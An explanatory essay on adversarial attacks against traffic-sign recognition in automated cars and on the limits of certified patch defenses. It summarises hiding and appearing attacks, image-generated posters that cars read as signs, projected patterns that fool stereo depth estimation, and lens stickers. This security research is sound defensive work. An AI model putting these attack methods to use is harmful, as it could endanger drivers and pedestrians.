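### Easier ways to attack a sign

An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need a carefully designed sticker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking the sign over works in any light and doesn't take the expertise needed to design a pattern, which may not work on the car's model.

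No patch certificate covers an attack that hides or replaces the whole sign. A poster over the entire sign leaves nothing visible from which to recover the correct label. If someone swaps a "30" sign for a genuine "80" sign, the photograph is an ordinary image of an "80" sign, and the classifier may well certify the label "80".

The usual reply is that people notice missing signs and report them, while a sticker that misleads only machines could stay up for months. *The Outline of Deception* treats stealth as important because a physical attack often has to stay in place for a long time. But some whole-sign attacks are also hard to notice. Pavlitska and colleagues describe lenticular signs, which look different from different angles, so a driver and a camera might see different signs.

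A certificate is therefore most useful against someone who wants to mislead self-driving cars over a long period without alerting anyone else, and does little to stop someone who wants to cause a single crash at one junction. Self-driving cars need to handle missing signs anyway, because signs blow over and some junctions never had the signs they needed.

### Light and lenses

The proofs also require every pixel outside the patch to stay the same. Blur and image processing make this doubtful, and some attacks change the whole image. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks that use lasers, shadows and the rolling shutter against sign readers. A rolling-shutter camera records an image row by row, so a rapidly flickering light can leave bands across the frame. Another attack puts a translucent sticker on the camera lens to keep a detector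 from finding stop signs.

A certificate can still cover a spot of projected light, as it can a shadow on the road, if the light stays inside the allowed square. The proofs don't cover light that spreads across the whole sign, and raising the size limit to include it wouldn't work because the masks would then hide the whole sign.

Attacks with light also have practical difficulties. A projector has to stay aimed at the sign, and a lens sticker requires access to the target car. But an attacker can switch a projector on for one passing car and leave nothing behind.

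### From the camera frame to the crop

In a hiding attack, the pattern makes the detector miss the sign, so the classifier receives no image to label.

Certified detectors such as ObjectSeeker are a partial answer. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a 2023 survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, reports that ObjectSeeker loses only about 1% of performance on clean images.

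However, combining a certified detector with a certified classifier does not certify the whole sign reader. The classifier's certificate assumes that the clean and attacked images have the same crop. Even if the detector is guaranteed to report the sign, a patch might slightly shift the box around it. After the crop is resized, a one-pixel shift can change nearly every pixel that the classifier receives.

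A joint proof could check every crop that the attacked detector might produce. If each edge of the box can move by up to two pixels in either direction, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible crops. At 666 predictions per crop, certifying one sign would take 416,250 predictions. Xiang and colleagues list certification of the whole driving system as an open problem. They suggest it could be easier than certifying one model, because the car can fall back on other sensors, or harder, because the system is more complex.

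### Hiding attacks on commercial cars

Published hiding attacks usually fail on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They tested three attacks from earlier research, including one by the team behind the original stop-sign stickers. The carmakers' software is secret, so the researchers designed each attack against two publicly available detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars.

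Some of the cars recognized only stop signs or only speed limit signs, which left five car-sign pairings. With three attacks and two detectors, that made 30 combinations. The team drove toward each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

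Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works 60% of the time still fails all three about 6% of the time. The results also apply only to attackers who don't know the car's model, while a certificate covers attackers who know everything about it.

### Cars that remember signs

This may be partly because many cars store a detected sign in memory until they pass it. Wang and colleagues put a sign in view of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars they tested still responded as if the sign were there.

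This makes hiding attacks harder, because a single correct detection can be enough for the car to store the sign. Appearing attacks, which make a car report a sign that isn't there, become easier for the same reason.

Suppose a car takes ten frames as it approaches, one detection is enough to store a sign, and the attack succeeds independently in each frame with probability q. A hiding attack then succeeds overall with probability q¹⁰, and an appearing attack with probability 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

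| Success rate per frame | Hides a real sign in all ten frames | Makes a false sign appear at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

Real frames are correlated because a sign looks similar from one frame to the next. If the attack worked in either all ten frames or none, memory would make no difference.

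Wang and colleagues used a similar formula, with distance segments instead of single frames, to reassess attacks they had printed and measured outdoors. One hiding attack worked in 56.8% of frames on average against the detector it was designed for, but its estimated success against a car with memory was only 6.6%. When they compared a hiding and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper on six unfamiliar detectors, the estimates with memory were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

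The effect of a misread sign depends on which label the car keeps. If it keeps the first one, the attacker has to succeed when the sign is far away and covers few pixels. If later labels replace earlier ones, an attack on a speed limit sign has to succeed close to the sign. A carmaker that uses a certified classifier therefore needs certificates for the distances at which the car reads the label it keeps.

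### Posters that become signs

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since developed a much stronger appearing attack, DiffSign, described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. It uses an image generator to make posters that look like artwork or logos to people but that a detector recognizes as road signs. During generation, DiffSign steers the image toward a higher detection score while keeping out giveaways such as the word "STOP".

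The researchers printed the DiffSign pictures as posters 60 cm square and drove two commercial cars past them, ten times in each setup, clearing the cars' memory after each run. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing, in 97% of runs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture showed a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one.

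No patch certificate covers this attack. The poster fills the whole crop, leaving no genuine sign from which a defense could recover the right answer. A certificate could help if the attacker changed only a small part of an ordinary billboard and the classifier had a label for "not a sign".

Researchers have attacked commercial sign readers since at least 2019, when Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues targeted a production car on a test track (*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*). They altered whole speed limit signs with gray patterns that looked like wear, screened about 1,500 designs on a television and printed a small selection. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. The team also counted freezing the sign reader for about a minute as a success.

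A certificate for a sign classifier would not cover any of the attacks that worked in these three studies, because they hid the sign from the detector, altered its entire surface or used a poster where there was no sign. But none of the teams tested small patches designed to change a sign's label, so the studies can't show how well such patches work on commercial cars.

### The attacker chooses the sign

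Certified accuracy is an average over test photographs, but an attacker can pick the weakest sign. In the GTSRB experiment by Saxena and colleagues, the better network had certificates for 60% of the images. If a town had 500 signs with the same mix of types and conditions, about 200 would lack a certificate in a typical photograph. An attacker who knew the model could photograph all 500 and work out which signs lacked one.

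The signs in the test photographs may also differ from those a car encounters. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) warns that results on standard datasets may not carry over to other places and uses.

A taxi company with a fixed service area could photograph every sign on its routes from different distances and in different weather, take the correct labels from the road authority's records, and compute a certificate for each photograph. This would give the company a list of vulnerable signs to inspect more often or mark on its map. The approach is less practical for a private car that may drive anywhere, and even a thorough survey can't cover every future view of a sign.

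A speed limit sign that fails certification in one frame because two masks hide its digits will probably fail in most frames, so taking several frames of each sign helps less than it would if frames were independent. If frames were independent and 60% of them had certificates, all ten frames of a sign would lack one only about 0.01% of the time. If the car takes a majority vote over ten frames, at least six must have certificates to guarantee the right result.

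### What a wrong label does

Not every misread sign causes harm. The cars that Wang and colleagues tested showed the sign to the driver, who can ignore a wrong display. A self-driving car that misses a stop sign may still notice crossing traffic and brake.

False signs can be dangerous. Ma and colleagues tested DiffSign in a driving simulator, and the car made an unnecessary emergency stop in all ten runs. Earlier posters never caused one because the car recognized them only at short range, too late to react.

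Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of attacks on whole autonomous vehicles from 21 papers and traced how altered inputs led to vehicle failures. A carmaker would need to trace the same sequence for its own car, because a certificate covers only one step in it. If the rest of the system already prevents a misread sign from causing harm, the certificate adds little safety.

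Some patterns cause harm without changing any label. Many robots and some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Their software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. The distance is the focal length in pixels times the gap between the cameras, divided by the shift. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 30 pixels.

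Stripes make this matching ambiguous. If they repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels fit almost as well as 30, and would put the object at 15 m and 7.5 m respectively. In a small patch, simple repetition doesn't always mislead the software. In one test for *DepthVanish* (2025), it estimated the distance to a plain repeated pattern as 7.1 m when the true distance was 7 m. *DepthVanish* then introduced striped patches with regular gaps, which did mislead the software.

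Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The pattern made part of the vehicle appear closer than it was, enough to trigger automatic braking. Rampazzi notes that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Such a pattern may easily fit within a patch size limit, but a certificate for a sign's label does not cover distance estimates.

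### Proof and security

The best argument for certificates is that attacks improve. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* counts 18 defenses that later work showed to be weaker than their designers had reported. Appearing attacks on signs have improved too. In a simulated comparison by Ma and colleagues, a poster from 2019 fooled eight detectors 17% of the time on average, while DiffSign fooled them 82.7% of the time. A car may stay on the road for many years, so the fact that 28 combinations failed in one test is poor evidence that it will stay secure.

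A certificate doesn't have this problem, since it covers every pattern that fits the threat model. Xiang and colleagues argue that vehicles need this kind of guarantee because unexpected failures are so dangerous, and they hope certified robustness will become a standard for building them.

Cullen and colleagues reply that a certificate is not the same as security. They write mainly about certificates against small changes spread over the whole image, but several of their points also apply to patches. A certificate for a camera frame shows that further small changes will not alter the label, but not that the label is right or that nobody has already attacked the image. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image, so that every image would have a certificate even though most of the labels would be wrong.

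Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so it excludes such a classifier, but a car on the road has no true labels to check its predictions against. Even *MRCert*'s certificates for camera frames do not show whether the classifier would have labeled the clean sign correctly.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no attack can succeed, and they recommend giving access only to trusted people. Restricting access would do little against the attacker that patch defenses assume, who knows the model and can compute the certificates.

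Cullen and colleagues worry more broadly about "security theater". A company that advertises guaranteed robustness may neglect other protections, and its customers may think the guarantee covers every attack. They argue that this false sense of security can outweigh the benefit of a better defense, in response to the objection that any improvement helps.

This risk seems real for road signs, because many practical attacks fall outside the certificates. That is a reason not to overstate what a certificate covers, but it doesn't weaken the proof. An uncertified patch defense would leave the same attacks uncovered and might also fail against new patches.

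### Redesigned signs, maps and other sensors

Road authorities could make the signs themselves harder to confuse. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, looked for better symbols and colors for seven types of sign. For each type, they trained networks on the original symbol and five alternatives, and kept the symbol that best resisted attack. They then used gradient descent to adjust the symbols' colors while continuing to train the network on attacked images.

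Accuracy against four square stickers covering about 5% of the image in total rose from 67.5% with the original signs to 83.9% with the redesigned ones. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 95.8% to 97.1%. In an online study, people correctly identified 93% of the redesigned signs and 94% of the original ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

These results come from computer-generated images and digital attacks, and they are not guarantees. Shua and colleagues say the method is not ready for use on roads. Countries would have to replace many signs, and some of the new colors might be difficult for color-blind drivers.

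Redesign could also help with certification. If the "30" and "80" signs in the earlier examples also had differently colored borders, two masks could still hide the first digit, but most of the border would stay visible, and a classifier could learn to tell the signs apart by its color. Nobody appears to have tested redesigned signs with a certified patch defense.

A map can protect a car without any new signs, because a sticker cannot change a speed limit stored in it. But maps can be out of date, and they often lack temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. A car that ignored every sign missing from its map would miss these. If the car always obeyed the lower of the map's limit and the camera's, a sticker could not make it speed up, but a false 5 km/h sign could still make it brake. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of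 them, found no evidence that the cars combined the camera with other sources.

Other sensors, such as lidar or radar, can prevent some of the consequences of a misread sign, for example by detecting a truck crossing the junction. Unlike a patch certificate, they can also help when a sign has fallen over or someone has covered it. A carmaker that can afford only one protection would probably gain more from a good map and a safe way to handle missing signs than from certifying the classifier.

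### Certificates in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example for a vision system. Its calculation uses how often the system makes hazardous errors, how often the car meets the situation in which they matter, and how often such an error leads to a crash. That situation occurs once every 500 m. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, the car moves about 1.1 m per frame, so it meets the situation about 0.0022 times per frame. The calculation cautiously assumes that every hazardous error causes a crash.

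A patch certificate can support a narrow claim within such a case. For example, a carmaker could use the results of Saxena and colleagues to claim that 1,200 of 2,000 named test images keep their correct label under any single square patch covering up to 2.4% of the crop. The carmaker should then assume that an attacker can cause an error on the other 800, and should include in the case the extra errors that the defense causes on clean images.

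Certificates can also help the carmaker compare classifiers and check software updates. If an update reduces the number of certified stop signs, engineers can investigate before they release it. The old certificates do not carry over to the updated model.

A certificate does not show that the car's whole sign-reading system resists attack, and it does not justify removing the map, the other sensors or the procedure for handling missing signs. It also cannot provide a crash rate, because nobody knows how often attacks will happen. Past attack rates are a weak guide, since one person with a printer could put stickers on every stop sign along a route in one night.
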